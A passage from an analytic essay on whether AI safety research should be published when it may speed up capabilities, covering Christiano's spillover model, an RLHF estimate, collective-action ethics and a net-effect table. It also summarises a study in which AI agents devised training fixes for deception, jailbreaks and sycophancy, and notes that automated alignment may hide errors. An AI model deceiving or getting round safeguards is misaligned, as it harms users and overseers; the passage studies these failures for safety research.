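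Christiano's *A* × *B* × *C* model gives a similar answer. In a comment on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, he put the safety share of researchers (*A*) at 1–10%, their accidental speed-up of capabilities (*B*) at 10% of what direct work would achieve, and the relative badness of a month's capability progress (*C*) at 10. That makes the harm 1–10% of the safety benefit. He lowered this to about 1% because he thought capability research makes up less than 30% of what brings AI forward, alongside things like better chips and product experience. He also thought that avoiding 30% of safety topics would be at least two to four times as damaging as reducing all safety work by 30%.

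The outcome depends on whether safety research finishes before dangerous AI arrives, but the ratio argument compares only percentages. Suppose safety research needs ten more years if done openly and dangerous AI is 12 years away, a margin of two years. If secrecy removed a 10% speed-up of capabilities, dangerous AI would arrive after 13.2 years. If secrecy also halved the speed of safety research, that research would take 20 years and finish 6.8 years after dangerous AI arrives. Secrecy increases the margin only if it slows safety research by less than about 11%. If spillovers speed up capabilities by only 1%, the limit falls to about 1.2%.

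Greenblatt's argument is strong against secrecy across the whole field but much weaker against withholding a few selected papers, which could do very little harm to safety.

Critics also dispute Greenblatt's assumption about spillovers. One replied that safety research can help capabilities disproportionately, and gave RLHF as an example. Greenblatt doubted the example but agreed that safety researchers could speed AI up substantially if they made discoveries that others would not soon have made and that increased profits more than research aimed at profits. He thought safety-minded people had plausibly sped AI up this much, but by working directly on capabilities.

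The earlier estimate for RLHF allows a rough test. Suppose ten people worked on RLHF for four years in a field of 2,000, and methods supplied 41% of growth. If they had worked on capabilities instead, they would have brought AI forward by about three days. The estimate of RLHF's effect through ChatGPT was five hours to a week, so *B* is between 0.07 and 2.3. If a chatbot trained only with supervised fine-tuning would have had an even chance of failing, the top of the range rises to nearly 5.

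Christiano says externalities become worth thinking about if *B* is 1 and a major consideration if it is 10. RLHF may therefore have been one of the exceptions, although the team and field sizes used here are guesses.

An average can hide such exceptions. If 99 papers have a *B* of 0.1 and one has a *B* of 50, the average is only 0.6, but that one paper accounts for 83% of the harm. A field like this should publish most of its work and look very carefully for the exceptions.

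### When AI systems do the safety research

Future AI systems may replace human safety researchers as well as capability researchers. In *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent*, Anthony DiGiovanni responds to people who think it unimportant to work now on s-risks, the risks of suffering on an enormous scale, because aligned AI systems can do that research later if alignment succeeds. He argues that the same discount applies to alignment research, since OpenAI's alignment team and, in part, Anthropic planned to hand much of that work to AI. One reader answered that he already discounted alignment research for this reason.

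DiGiovanni lists reasons for people to do some of the work anyway. They need practice to recognise good research and to provide training examples for AI systems that do research. They may learn that the problem is too hard and that nobody should deploy such systems. Human choices at the start may affect every later generation of AI. He thinks these reasons support early work on s-risks too, though he accepts that alignment work probably makes more difference. He adds that reducing races between labs seems hard to delegate to AI.

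*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how far AI can already replace human safety work. It covered ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open-weight model. Each method had about 30 minutes on one chip.

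A method's score was the share of the gap to perfect safety that it closed, averaged over three to five benchmarks. The averaging made the whole score zero if the method failed on any one of them. The agents could not train the model on a stronger model's answers, and the test rejected methods that clearly damaged mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following. A separate benchmark that the agents never saw was used to check whether the improvement carried over.

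For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers each had up to eight hours to design a method for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Excluding training hardware, each agent cost about $4 an hour, or roughly $130 for five agents over that time. The researchers earned $150 an hour.

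Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. This comparison overstates the difference, because the human figure is an average over six people's proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The researchers also couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents reported the best of about 150 attempts.

In a further test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving the training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. Its changes closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Both figures cover only the ten chosen failures.

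These results justify a heavy discount on human work aimed at improving a known safety benchmark. But the agents relied on published research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one known technique, and when Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier work, the score fell from 29% to 21%. That was a single run, but it suggests that published safety research may become more valuable because agents can build on it immediately.

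The discount should be much smaller for work that is hard to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI-run research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. A lab could then be confident in a model that it had failed to align. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each experiment slow. They think alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

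One forecaster's rough scores for ten research areas also suggest that AI can speed up capability research more easily than safety research. On a scale where 10 is easiest to speed up, capability areas averaged 6.5 and safety areas 5.2, mainly because capability research has clearer measures of success. Alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.0. A critic replied that capability research will also become harder to measure once models can do tasks that take weeks, while many safety experiments will remain short. Both may be right about different kinds of safety work, so a single discount for the whole field would be misleading.

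### If everyone reasons this way

A team may estimate its own effect correctly and still worry about what happens if every team uses the same argument. Glover (1975) treated "someone else will do it" as one of several arguments that a single act is insignificant. In his best-known example, which concerns small shares, a hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, in the version quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013), each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager notices the loss of any single bean, but they all go just as hungry as before.

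Glover answered that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm to each villager. This reasoning suits AI well, because a dangerous system can arrive slightly earlier or later. If a hundred papers each bring it forward by a day, each paper's share is one day, although nobody could notice so small a difference. Derek Parfit similarly counted it as a mistake in "moral mathematics" to ignore very small chances, or very small effects on very many people.

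The small benefits to safety add up too, and Glover's principle is about small effects, not effects that someone else would have caused anyway. If another bandit would have taken the same bean a minute later, the thief still behaved badly, but the theft only deprived the villager of the bean a minute sooner.

Kagan (2011) describes a harder case, in which enough people acting together cause harm but no single act seems to change the outcome. Suppose a lab would abandon its safety rules only after ten competing papers appeared, so that the tenth paper caused all the damage. A team that thinks any number from zero to nine is equally likely to have appeared already should count a tenth of the damage as the expected effect of its own paper.

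People might also use the argument to excuse almost anything. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) describes one response, keeping the reasoning secret from most people, but that is impractical for a field that debates it online. Publishing the estimate with the paper seems a better safeguard, since critics can then check whether the supposed rivals existed.

A separate objection is about fairness. Pomona College's notes from 2019 point out that refusing to do your part can be unfair even if it makes no difference to the outcome. If other labs are giving something up by withholding risky methods, a lab that publishes takes advantage of their restraint. This objection applies only where such restraint exists or people are trying to establish it.

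In *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference* (2014), MacAskill applied replaceability to people who take well-paid jobs to give money to charity. He considered the objections that some of these jobs do harm and that taking them may violate a person's integrity. A defender can answer that refusing such a job protects nobody if a replacement would have done the same harm. But 80,000 Hours notes that people who are a good fit for a job probably aren't especially replaceable. Similarly, a team that takes on a project because it is unusually good at it shouldn't assume that others would soon do equally well. The difference the team makes is therefore larger, in both benefits and harms.

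Conjecture demanded a higher burden of proof for work that advances capabilities, and wanted the case for deliberate capability work to be "overwhelming". Such work brings money and prestige, so people easily find arguments for it, and any one group can go ahead alone. If five teams have the same dangerous result and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe, there is a 67% chance that at least one publishes it.

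Rohin Shah replied that among the safety researchers he knew, social pressure and discomfort about contributing to a catastrophe mostly pushed towards caution. Christiano wanted critics to make their case in detail instead of repeating the conclusion in stronger moral language. Conjecture's warning about acting alone is still a good reason to show a risky result to other teams first. But demanding an overwhelming case whenever spillover is possible would also block useful safety work, so it makes more sense to require that the expected benefit exceed the harm by a stated factor.

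### A two-sided estimate

Suppose a safety team starts a line of research that supplies 10% of progress in safety and 2% of growth in effective compute. Without publication, others would start the same line after a lag and stay that far behind. As in the earlier calculation, the lasting effect on each field is the lag multiplied by the line's share in that field. Suppose also that a day lost to faster capabilities does twice as much harm as a day of safety progress does good, so *C* is 2. The next table uses 30-day months and halves the days of safety progress so that they can be compared directly with the days lost.

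| Capability lag (months) | Safety lag (months) | Harm (days) | Benefit (days, halved) | Net (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 4.8 | 12.0 | +7.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.5 | +0.9 |
| 8 | 24 | 4.8 | 36.0 | +31.2 |
| 8 | 1 | 4.8 | 1.5 | −3.3 |
| 24 | 8 | 14.4 | 12.0 | −2.4 |

When the lags are equal, shortening both from eight months to one makes the net benefit of publication smaller but still positive. The safety lag might be 24 months if companies would use the method without publishing or studying it. It might be one month if AI agents could quickly produce the same improvement in safety by another route, while companies would still take eight months to find the commercial use. In that case publication does more harm than good, as it does whenever the capability lag is eight months and the safety lag is below 3.2 months.

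The last row could describe a deep finding about how networks work that companies would take two years to reach but other safety researchers would reach in eight months. Publishing it is harmful even though its share of safety progress is five times its share of capability progress.

The value of *C* matters as much as the lags. With equal lags, publication does more harm than good whenever *C* is above 5. This is the case at Christiano's value of 10, but at the value of about 1 from Gan's model, the benefit is well above the harm. A team that adopts Conjecture's caution and requires the benefit to be three times the harm would also withhold the paper in the first row, where the benefit is only 2.5 times the harm.

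The attention a paper attracts can change the sign of the net result even when the two lags are equal, because the effect of attention doesn't necessarily shrink when the lags do. If the paper's publicity brought capabilities forward by one more day that nobody else's work would have caused, the net result would fall to +6.2 days in the first row and become slightly negative in the second.
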